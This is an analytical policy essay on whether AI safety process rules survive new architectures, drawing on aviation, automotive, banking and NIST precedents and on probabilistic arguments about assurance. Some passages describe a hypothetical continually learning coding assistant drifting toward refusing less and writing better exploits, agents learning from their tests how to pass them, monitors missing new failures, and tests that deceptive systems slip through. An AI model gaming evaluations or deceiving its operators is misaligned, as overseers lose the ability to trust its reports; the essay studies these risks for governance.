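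Hadfield would go further and take the technical work away from developers. In the "regulatory markets" that she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed, a government sets the outcome it wants, such as that an AI model makes developing a biological weapon no easier than existing methods and tools do. The government then licenses private firms that compete to turn this outcome into tests and requirements. Each developer must choose one of these firms and meet its requirements, and each licensed firm must keep showing the government that its methods achieve the outcome.

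This would reduce the democratic deficit, because elected governments would decide how much risk to accept. The outcome in the example is also defined without reference to any architecture, so it would apply unchanged to a laboratory planner. But a licensed firm would still have to invent a test for the planner, and the government would have to judge whether the test worked. Competition might lead firms to invent one sooner, but it can't guarantee that they will. The sceptic is right about the evidence but otherwise too harsh, since a duty to find a test is worth having even before the test exists.

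### When a system never stops learning

Many process rules have their greatest effect just before release, when a company can still hold the system back. That moment matters less if the system keeps learning afterward. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant, CodeBot, that updates its weights whenever a user accepts or rejects a suggestion.

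Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware. Over the next six months, it works with many security researchers who have good reasons to discuss software flaws, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Users, mostly honest ones, sometimes object when it refuses a request. CodeBot learns that giving way usually pleases people, so it refuses less often. Its safety report is now out of date, even though nobody has attacked it.

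Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, give a formal description. In slightly simplified notation, a system that receives input *x* draws its output *y* from a probability distribution

*p*(*y* | *z*_t, *x*)

where *z*_t is its internal state after *t* interactions, including its memories and weights. In a frozen system *z*_t always equals *z*₀, so a test before release samples the same distribution that users will meet. In a learning system, evaluators sample *p*(*y* | *z*₀, *x*) and users meet *p*(*y* | *z*_t, *x*). A developer with a million users can't test a million diverging copies after every update.

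Monitoring after release doesn't automatically fill the gap. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate their monitors on the version they tested, so a monitor may raise alarms about inputs the system has since learned to handle and miss new kinds of failure. Learning can also have unexpected side effects. When a developer rewarded a model for a "Nerdy" personality in ordinary training, the model began mentioning goblins more often.

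Forbidding AI systems to learn after release may not make them safer, even though it would be the simplest rule. *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues that as the world changes, a frozen system either gets worse or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. A learning system might also adapt to a new safety law without its developer having to train a replacement from scratch. These arguments support letting systems adapt, but they don't show that anyone can tell when a system has adapted badly.

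A better response is to change the event that triggers the duty. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", under which a developer must evaluate a system again once it has changed by a set amount from the version that evaluators saw. Suppose the released CodeBot refuses 990 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the developer must stop and reassess if a later version refuses fewer than 970. A drift bound detects only the kinds of change it measures, so a version that refuses 985 would stay within this one even if it had become far better at exploiting software flaws.

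Another problem with repeated testing is that an agent that learns from everything may also learn from its tests how to pass them. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose suspending the system's learning during each test. They also propose letting copies of the system learn from simulated users, some of them hostile, in a sandbox (a closed test environment) and tracking how the copies' behaviour changes. Developers could use these records to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed agent's behaviour will change.

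Knowing exactly how an agent learns might not be enough to predict its long-term behaviour, because small differences in its experience could grow exponentially. The same problem limits weather forecasts. Two nearly identical copies of an agent that diverge in this way would demonstrate the problem, but testing any number of copies that don't diverge cannot rule it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose learning methods that keep behaviour predictable, and to pause or reverse the learning when predictions begin to fail.

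Ball and Ramakrishnan's disclosure proposal suits an agent like CodeBot better than rules tied to a release do. A developer would report at regular intervals on whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, so nobody would have to decide when an old model had become a new one. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability. This duty is less useful for CodeBot, which can become a capable hacker without any such decision. The regular report could still reveal the change if the developer's tests detected it.

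Lawmakers can fix the phrase "before release" by replacing it with a calendar date or a measured amount of change. The evidence is harder to fix because it depends on methods researchers are only beginning to build for predicting how a system will learn.

### A new architecture from a new company

The argument that process rules survive a change of architecture assumes that the company building the new system already has the procedures. A large developer's safety committee can switch from reviewing language models to reviewing planners, but a start-up that invents a better planner may have 12 employees and no committee.

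Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains how a technical change could increase the number of companies developing advanced AI. Only a few companies can afford the chips needed to train ever larger models, and regulators can watch those few. If progress came to depend on something else, demand for the chips might fall, more companies could catch up, and researchers might leave the leading laboratories to found their own. Caputo thinks European regulators have probably relied in practice on knowing who the leading developers are. The UK's AI Security Institute, which built its approach on expertise and relationships with companies, could also have too many developers to evaluate.

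Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a law based on company size may prove too narrow. Their sample text covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, deliberately exempting start-ups. They would keep such a law for the largest developers even if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) likewise calls rules about organizations "a foundational layer rather than a standalone solution". It says such rules work less well when developers publish their models' weights or when responsibility is spread across many parties.

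This danger may be smaller than it sounds. After OpenAI introduced reasoning models in September 2024, nearly all the other leading companies copied the approach by the following summer, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note. If a start-up's planner works, large developers with safety staff may soon build planners too. Caputo also expects companies to look for new forms of scaling, which would again favour those with the most computing power. Even if the number of developers grows, there will probably be fewer technical approaches than companies. A regulator could learn what the best systems of each type can do and monitor each approach without inspecting every developer that uses it.

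Hadfield's proposal for a national register of advanced models would help regulators find new developers. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how it trained and tested a model and what it knows about the risks. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was on the register, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. An unknown start-up would therefore come to the government's attention when it tried to sell its planner to a large customer.

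This would find the company, but it wouldn't give it a working safety department. A regulator could require one, but people need time to learn how to run it. The most dangerous period for a new architecture may well be the first year, when its inventors know more about it than anyone else but have the least experience of managing risk.

### Definitions that name an architecture

A rule whose duties don't depend on a model's design may still refer to design when defining who has those duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn against tying the law to the features of models, but their sample law names a type of model in its definition. It applies to the development of advanced AI models, "particularly deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures", trained on large and diverse datasets with the aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks.

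This probably does no harm in the three test cases, because all of them use deep neural networks and "particularly" introduces an example without excluding anything else. A planner that only steers warehouse robots might fall outside the definition because its tasks are not intellectual enough, whatever its architecture. Lawyers could argue longer over whether the definition covers a system that relies mainly on explicit logical rules and learns very little from data. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention reasoning that combines neural networks with symbols as a possible source of progress. They offer the text as an illustration, and lawmakers could delete the reference to neural networks without damaging the rest.

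Rules could also define the most advanced systems by performance. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as "frontier AI" if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks, a definition that doesn't mention architecture. But a company knows what it has spent before it trains a system and learns how the system performs only afterwards, so performance is an awkward trigger for duties that should begin earlier. Many benchmarks also consist of written questions, and a planning system that can't read would score zero on them.

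The laws now in force rely more on numbers. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that exact numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing training thresholds don't count the computing a model uses when it runs. It cites four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, enlarging an existing model, or letting the model compute for longer on each question. A new architecture that learns more with less computing would be a fifth way.

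The second statement in the argument therefore needs a correction: architecture can affect whether a developer has any obligations, even if it may not affect what those obligations are. The European Union's AI Act partly allows for this. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and Caputo explains that the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities. To use that power, officials have to find out that the model exists and have some way of measuring what it can do.

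## How earlier process standards fared when the technology changed

Engineers and regulators in aviation, road vehicles and banking wrote detailed process rules before neural networks were common in their fields. When machine learning arrived, they had to decide what to do with those rules. NIST faced a smaller version of this problem with its own AI framework.

### Aviation software

DO-178C, which dates from 2011, is the main standard for software on board aircraft. It has five levels, from Level A, where a software failure could be catastrophic, down to Level E, where a failure would not affect safety. Developers must meet more objectives at higher levels.

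Some of these objectives concern traceability. Suppose an alarm must sound if the aircraft is below 1,000 feet with its landing gear up. The programmer writes a line of code that checks both conditions, and records which requirement the line serves. A reviewer can then trace the link in either direction to find requirements that haven't been implemented yet and code that serves no requirement, which probably shouldn't be there.

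Other objectives concern structural coverage. Developers write tests based on the requirements, run them and measure how much of the code the tests exercised. At Level A, developers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the alarm, this takes three tests: low with the gear up (alarm), low with the gear down (no alarm), and high with the gear up (no alarm). If no test reaches a piece of code, either a test is missing or the program does something the requirements don't call for.

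Aviation certification includes examining the code because external testing can't establish the reliability needed. Regulators want a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. In the pharmacy example, 300 harmless answers supported an upper limit of 1 per cent on the rate of harmful ones. By the same arithmetic, supporting a limit of one failure per billion hours would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure.

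Now suppose that a neural network reads runway signs from a camera image. Each layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes

*y* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

where *W* and *b* contain the weights and *f* is a simple fixed function. The code for this is a short loop of multiplications and additions. What the network has learned about signs is all in *W* and *b*, which a training algorithm set and no programmer wrote.

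In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) compared DO-178C's objectives with machine-learning software. They concluded that developers can't meet the traceability objectives for a trained network, because nobody can match its weights to the functions they carry out. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a research report for Europe's aviation regulator on the underlying problem: "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic".

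Structural coverage fails in a different way, because every image goes through the same loop and almost any test exercises the whole program. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input covered 100 per cent of the code. A developer can therefore meet the coverage objective with one picture of a runway sign and learn almost nothing about how the network will treat other images. The rule carries over in two of the three senses, since its wording still applies and it is easier than ever to carry out, but the evidence it produces is no longer informative.

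The rest of DO-178C was easier to apply to neural networks. Dmitriev and colleagues found that the objectives for planning, quality assurance and configuration management (controlling versions and changes) are "mainly independent of the technology". Developers can meet these objectives for a neural network at any software level. At Level D, they can meet every objective in the standard, because that level doesn't require structural coverage or traceability down to the detailed design.

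*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, agreed on how evidence about a small neural network could satisfy the existing rules. The network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins deliberately chose a Level D function, which leaves the decision to the pilot. The company gave the FAA details of the network's design, training data and test results.

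*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) attempts the same exercise for a sign-reading network one level up, at Level C, where gaps appear. It reports that no relevant measure exists of how well tests cover the network's detailed requirements, and that the European guidance has no corresponding objective for such coverage.

### What aviation regulators added

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first guidance on machine learning in December 2021 and a second version in March 2024. The guidance kept the requirements-based approach for the aircraft system as a whole, but accepted that the parts that learn from data need "significant adaptations or changes" to existing methods. For those parts, it replaced the existing methods with learning assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the trained model meets its requirements and performs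 well on inputs that were not in its training data.

Under this guidance, a developer checks the data instead of tracing lines of code. It must show that the training and test data are accurate and cover the conditions in which the system will operate, and record how it produced each version of the model. It must also test the model on independent data, show that the model remains stable under small disturbances, and estimate how much worse the model might perform on new inputs.

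EASA did not regard this as a full substitute. Because methods for the hardest objectives were not ready, it said it would initially accept no supervised learning (training on labelled examples) at Levels A and B, which cover the functions where a failure would do the most harm. It would accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at Level D.

Formal rules followed slowly. EASA proposed its first AI regulation in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September the agency had yet to respond to those comments, and that a second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a third version of its guidance for comment (EASA, 2026). Earlier versions did not cover reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (which reasons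 with explicit rules) or systems that operate with no human present, so this version adds them.

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been writing a common industry standard. They formed a joint committee in 2019 and published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), which identifies where existing standards fall short. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), describe a draft that adds a stage for machine learning and leaves the existing system-level standards unchanged. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The first edition is to cover only supervised learning models that stop learning before they are used in flight, at Level C or below.

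The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026. By the autumn, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The page also listed a study of what reinforcement learning would require, due in mid-2027. The standard will appear at least seven years after the committee began work and 15 years after DO-178C.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is also concerned that the draft emphasizes how developers build a model over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA wants developers to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behaviour outside the conditions it was designed for, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The FAA has more experience with process standards than most regulators, and it wants more technical checks for this new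 technology.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics and software in cars, also dates from 2011. It rates hazards from A to D, but here D is the most serious. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) summarize its approach as the principle that if engineers develop software with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptably low. This principle concerns how carefully people work and does not require measuring how often the software fails.

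*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) found that machine learning affected only two of the standard's ten parts, those on hazard analysis and on software. But within the software part, about 40 per cent of the techniques for individual components did not apply to machine learning. One of them forbids programmers to use the same variable name for several purposes, because this confuses reviewers, but a trained network has nothing that corresponds to a variable name.

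ISO 26262 depended on one way of writing software even before neural networks arrived. The same bias towards conventional programming languages also makes it hard to accept software written in functional or logic programming languages, which were mature well before 2011. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) notes that the standard already exempted model-based development, in which engineers design software as a model before producing code, from some of its requirements.

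Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard specify the intent of each technique instead of its details. For example, it could replace the rule on variable names with a requirement to use "accepted clarity increasing techniques". That wording would still apply after almost any change of technology, but someone would have to decide what makes a neural network clearer and whether any available method achieves it.

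A year later, Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the standard's verification and testing would remain usable. They gave each method *m* a weight *R*(*m*) of 2 if the standard highly recommends it and 1 if it merely recommends it. They set *C*(*m*) to 1 if engineers could still use the method and 0 if they could not, and calculated

*S* = Σ *C*(*m*)*R*(*m*) / Σ *R*(*m*)

which is the weighted share of methods that survive. Verification here includes reading through a design to check it against its specification, while testing means running the software.

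| Situation | Verification methods that survive | Testing methods that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have a specification but can't interpret the software | 26 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Engineers can interpret the software but have no specification | 50 per cent | 52 per cent |

The first row covers an engineer who has an opaque network and a clear statement of what it should do. The engineer can still run 97 per cent of the tests but can no longer use three quarters of the verification methods. Even the tests that can be run may not include the rare situations in which a network makes a dangerous mistake, because these are often missing from the data.

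The second row matters because many driving tasks are hard to specify. No list of rules fully defines what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train a network on examples. Partial rules can help. Salay and colleagues suggest rejecting any supposed pedestrian more than nine feet tall, for instance. But ISO 26262 assumes a complete specification, and a set of examples doesn't definitively cover the cases it leaves out. The 2017 analysis credits this point to a 2012 paper, published only a year after the standard appeared.

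ISO 26262's hazard analysis could also miss hazards that arise when nothing malfunctions, because the standard defines a hazard as a source of harm caused by "malfunctioning behaviour". For example, a car may fail to recognize a person pushing a bicycle even though its camera works properly and its software runs exactly as built. A driver may also trust an automated steering system too much and stop watching the road. Engineers who followed the definition strictly could leave both hazards out of their analysis.

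ISO 21448, published as a provisional specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022, covers such hazards. Salay and Czarnecki examined the draft and observed that it dealt with performance limits through hazard analysis and tests of the whole vehicle, but set no requirements for developing the software. ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification for AI in road vehicles, followed in December 2024, 13 years after ISO 26262 and 12 years after the paper on specifications. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and adds guidance on data, on developing AI components, and on arguing that those components are safe.

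### Bank models

In April 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted the guidance in 2017. Under it, banks kept an inventory of their models, had independent staff validate each one, and monitored the results.

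Much of this works for any model that makes numerical predictions. If a credit model predicts that 3 per cent of a group of borrowers will default, the bank can wait a year and count the defaults, whether the model is a simple formula or a neural network. A validator also has to judge whether the model's design makes sense, which is harder with a neural network. If a language model drafts letters to customers, the validator may also have no later number to check the letters against.

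On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version covers similar ground, including development, validation, monitoring and governance, but defines a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions on their own) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The regulators said they planned to ask the public for information on how banks use such systems.

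The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised that generative and agentic AI are still subject to the general expectations for risk management and governance at banks. But those expectations are less specific than the guidance on models, and the American Banker article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that bankers must now work out many questions about agentic AI themselves.

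This case is evidence against the idea that process standards carry over easily to new technology. Duties such as keeping an inventory, appointing independent validators and monitoring results should survive a change of architecture, yet the regulators chose not to extend their guidance to the new systems. Technology may not be the whole explanation, though, because the regulators may simply have wanted lighter supervision. The revised guidance is not enforceable for any model, and according to the OCC bulletin, supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from it.

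### NIST's additions to its own framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, which it calls a "living document", in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. The Generative AI Profile of July 2024 kept the framework's four functions and added more than 200 suggested actions under its existing subcategories.

What NIST had to add was mostly content about risk. The profile lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

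- false statements that a model presents with confidence, violent or hateful material, obscene or abusive material, and misleading information on a large scale
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and new kinds of cyberattack
- leaks of personal data, violations of intellectual property, and biased or uniform output
- people trusting a system too much or misunderstanding it, components of uncertain origin, and damage to the environment

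A company could have found all of these risks by applying the 2023 framework carefully, since *Map* already required it to identify what could go wrong. NIST evidently thought many companies would not. A general duty to look for risks is more useful after the technology changes if someone also tells companies what others have found.

Other additions covered particular settings. In April 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security adapted the four functions for owners of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Its guidelines cover attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install them. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents working together.

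NIST produced the generative AI profile in 18 months, far less time than the aviation and car committees took. It was faster partly because its task was easier. It was writing voluntary advice and did not have to decide which test result would make a model safe enough to use.

### Which requirements survived

The table sets out the four cases, with time counted from the publication of the original rules.

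| Field | Original rules | What fell short | What authorities added | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | DO-178C, 2011 | Tracing code to requirements; structural coverage | EASA guidance on learning assurance; SAE and EUROCAE standard, still in draft | 10 years to the first guidance; at least 15 to the standard |
| Road vehicles | ISO 26262, 2011 | Techniques tied to code; complete specifications; definition of a hazard | ISO 21448; ISO/PAS 8800 | 8 years to the first version of ISO 21448; 13 to ISO/PAS 8800 |
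| Banking | Model-risk guidance, 2011 | Coverage of generative and agentic AI | Revised guidance that leaves them out | 15 years |
| AI in general | NIST framework, 2023 | Detail on the risks of generative AI | Generative AI Profile | 18 months |

Broadly, the management requirements survived while committees rewrote the technical ones, as largely happened in aviation and medical devices. The medical-device risk standard ISO 14971, for example, stayed in use. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a proposal for the US Department of Defense, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) list a companion document that explains how to apply the standard to machine learning.

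The summary is wrong about tests, which are technical but mostly survived. Engineers could still run almost all of ISO 26262's tests on an opaque network, and at Level D they could still test aviation software against its requirements. The requirements that failed involved looking inside the software and understanding it. A better distinction is therefore between requirements that deal with the system from the outside and those that depend on how it works.

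Some management requirements failed too. ISO 26262's hazard analysis process needed a supplement because its definition of a hazard contained an assumption about how things go wrong. A procedure can lead people to look for the hazards of an older technology even when none of its steps depends on architecture. The banking regulators left generative AI out of their whole guidance, including the sections on governance.

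The runway-sign network is the closest precedent for a model that reasons in vectors, because engineers can still test it from the outside but can't check it by reading its workings. Aviation regulators could respond to losing that second check by keeping neural networks out of critical functions, since no airliner may fly without their approval. California's regulators have no comparable power over a new AI model. The European code's rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risks comes closer, though the developer is the first to decide whether the risks are acceptable.

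There is much less historical support for applying process rules to an agent that keeps learning after release. Dmitriev and colleagues excluded such systems from their analysis, and so did the SAE and EUROCAE committee. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI and will start by approving only learned AI. Dmitriev and colleagues found that configuration management still works, but they were considering a network with frozen weights, for which engineers can say exactly which version is on the aircraft.

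These cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they are not a random sample of process standards. Aviation and car-making have strong safety cultures and publish their disagreements, whereas a standard that adapted without trouble, or that companies quietly stopped following, would produce fewer papers. The cases are therefore better evidence of how process rules fail than of how often they fail. Kapusta and colleagues remark that people often ignore the existing literature on risk management when they build AI systems, even though much of it would apply.

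Counting from 2011 exaggerates the delays, because hardly anyone wanted to put a neural network in an aircraft that year. Counting from 2019, when the aviation committee was created, gives at least seven years for a first edition limited to one type of learning and to less critical functions. If a new architecture spread in about a year, as reasoning models did, and standards bodies worked at aviation's pace, companies would use it for six years under rules written for its predecessor.

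## How much a compliant process tells us about a system

A company can comply fully with rules written for an older architecture while it builds something new. According to statement (4) of the argument for carrying over, that compliance gives assurance about the new system. This claim is more reasonable than it sounds, because for some systems nobody has found a much better source of assurance than a record of how carefully people built them.

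### Where testing runs out

Aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is less strict than it may look. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years could meet this limit and still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

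The 3 billion hours of testing in the aviation example follow from a short calculation. If software fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing no failure in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*). To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need this chance to be no more than 5 per cent, so

*t* = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

or about 340,000 years, all of them without a failure. Testers can divide the hours among many copies of the software, but this does not help enough. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, considered software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculate that merely waiting for the first failure would take more than a million years with one copy and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

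Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by a different argument. An observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failing should give it a *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*) chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. After a billion perfect hours, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next billion. To be more confident than that, the observer must start with a strong belief in the software and have some reason for it.

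Engineers have tried to avoid the problem by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement in reliability. But the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Separate teams could also write several versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote. This would work very well if the versions failed independently. But in an experiment described by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions of one program each handled a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than independence would predict.

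Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can put questions to thousands of copies at once. If about 3 million answers were all harmless, that would support a limit of one harmful answer in a million, and a large developer could run that many tests. But someone has to grade the answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their paper after 20 years and found that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. More of the doubt now concerned the test oracle, which is whatever decides if an answer is right. Pharmacists can act as the oracle for dangerous drug combinations, but a developer may have no oracle for deception.

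The strongest argument for process evidence is that when tests can't demonstrate the required reliability, much of the remaining evidence is how people built the system. Aviation has relied on process evidence for decades. DO-178B, the predecessor of today's standard for aircraft software, prescribed good practice instead of a numerical limit on software errors, because no available method could estimate them reliably enough. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 1993 that this amounted to demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting an "insufficient method of certification", but aircraft software has an excellent safety record.

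### Good processes and flawed products

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), by a National Research Council committee on software safety, contains the strongest statement of the opposing view. Factories can rely on process evidence because they make thousands of identical items. Measuring a sample of bolts shows how well the process works, and therefore how good the unmeasured bolts are likely to be. Software developers rarely make the same thing twice, so evidence about one program is little help in predicting the quality of the next. The committee accepted that a better process can lead to better software, but warned that "even an organization with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software".

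One of its examples is an accident at Warsaw airport in September 1993. The software on an Airbus A320 blocked reverse thrust unless both main landing gears were compressed, which was supposed to show that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft landed in heavy winds and slid along the wet runway for nine seconds before reverse thrust became available, then overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software met its specification, so an auditor comparing the two would have found nothing wrong. The mistake was the specification's assumption that an aircraft on the ground always compresses both gears.

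The National Research Council committee therefore wanted developers to state exactly which properties a system has and to present evidence for them, and it would have treated software as "guilty until proven innocent". Developers could choose their own methods, so this approach is as technology-neutral as ISO/IEC 42001, and process rules have no special advantage in that respect. The drawback is that a developer who can't produce the evidence may have to simplify the system or not build it at all.

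The committee saw value in process. Without careful records, for instance, nobody can show that the software in use is the software engineers tested. The committee also thought that the excellent record of aircraft software was probably due largely to the industry's safety culture, and that much of the benefit of DO-178B might come from the culture its rules encourage. If so, a process standard can make systems safer on average without giving an outsider much help in telling which ones are safe.

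Could a long run of successes close this gap? Suppose a development method has produced *n* systems and all of them met their safety target. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who began with no opinion of the method should expect the next system to succeed with probability

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After ten successes this is 11/12, which still leaves a one-in-twelve chance of failure. The formula also assumes that the next system belongs to the same population as the earlier ones. Engineers have no accepted measure of similarity between programs, and Littlewood and Strigini were unsure whether even an automatic landing system and an electronic flight-control system were similar enough. A language model and a planner built on a learned model of the world have much less in common.

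In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, still could not agree on what compliance showed about a system's dependability.

The committee's recommended alternative, a structured argument with evidence that developers call a safety case, is also hard to carry out for AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of a safety case on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and concluded that high confidence would be very difficult to reach even in individual claims, especially those about the future. Small doubts also accumulate. If a case rests on ten independent claims and an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, explain that if the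 claims might not be independent, the cautious method is to add the doubts, which leaves 50 per cent in this example. They consider both calculations too pessimistic when several claims support the same conclusion in different ways.

### Combining tests with evidence of care

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how an assessor can combine process evidence with test results. The work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two separate systems can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody would claim that it has no faults. The backup uses hard-wired circuits and is simple enough that it might have no design faults.

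Normally an assessor can't multiply the failure rates of two such systems, because an emergency that defeats one is likely to be difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby get round this by asking whether the backup contains any design fault that could cause a critical failure, which is a question about the backup as a whole and not about a particular emergency. Let *p*_A be the chance that the main system fails in an emergency and *p*_B the chance that the backup has such a fault. A backup without one always works, if we ignore worn-out parts. If we assume pessimistically that a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does, then

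P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

Tests on simulated emergencies can support a figure for *p*_A, such as 1 in 1,000, and careful development and close analysis of the design can support one for *p*_B, such as 1 in 100. The product is 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby then add another 1 in 100,000 for mistakes that affect both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs, which brings the total to about 2 in 100,000.

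Littlewood and Rushby think the practices in DO-178B are best understood as producing evidence that software may be perfect, meaning only that it will never fail critically. But they describe knowledge of the development process as "of limited use" for estimating a particular system's reliability, because one system can differ greatly from the average.

Engineers can reasonably hope to make a short program perfect if they can analyse it completely, but not a language model with billions of weights. The method could still help with some AI systems. For example, a company with a laboratory planner could add a simple interlock that keeps the robot arm away from the pathogen freezer, and a record of careful work on the interlock would be good evidence about it. Nobody has a comparably simple device that stops a model from deceiving its operators. A new architecture would probably also require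 a larger allowance for shared mistakes, because the engineers who build the system and those who build its safeguards may misunderstand the new hazards in the same way.

### An invented example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much an audit and a test might each change our estimate that a system is safe. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 90 per cent of the AI systems that companies want to release are safe, meaning that they do not deceive their operators. An auditor examines each company's process and passes the companies behind 95 per cent of the safe systems and 60 per cent of the unsafe ones. The second figure is high because a well-run company can easily build an unsafe system without knowing it.

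If the company passes, the chance that its system is safe is

(0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60) = 0.855 / 0.915 ≈ 93.4 per cent

The company also gives the system a technical test for deception, which 95 per cent of safe systems and 10 per cent of unsafe ones pass. If the test's errors are independent of the audit's, a system that gets through both is safe with probability

(0.855 × 0.95) / (0.855 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.10) ≈ 99.3 per cent

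The company then adopts a new architecture, and 80 per cent of unsafe systems built on it pass the test. Replacing 0.10 with 0.80 gives 94.4 per cent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 proposed systems.

| Evidence | Safe systems that get through | Unsafe systems that get through | Chance that a system that gets through is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 90.0 per cent |
| Audit | 855 | 60 | 93.4 per cent |
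| Audit and working test | 812 | 6 | 99.3 per cent |
| Audit and weakened test | 812 | 48 | 94.4 per cent |

When the figure falls from 99.3 to 94.4 per cent, eight times as many unsafe systems get through. The auditor's file is the same in both cases. It records that staff ran the required test, that the system passed and that a manager signed the release. A customer who had learned to trust such files under the old architecture would still assume that the figure was 99.3 per cent.

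The strength of each piece of evidence depends on how much more often safe systems pass than unsafe ones. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure of this kind, the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates. The ratio is about 1.6 for the audit, 9.5 for the working test and 1.2 for the weakened test. The test therefore provides most of the assurance in the example, and most of that assurance is lost when the test is weakened.

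The result also depends on the starting figure of 90 per cent. A sceptic who began at 50 per cent would reach 61 per cent after the audit and 94 per cent after the working test, but only 65 per cent after the weakened test. A sceptical starting point is reasonable for a design nobody has used before, and it makes the weakening of the test much more serious.

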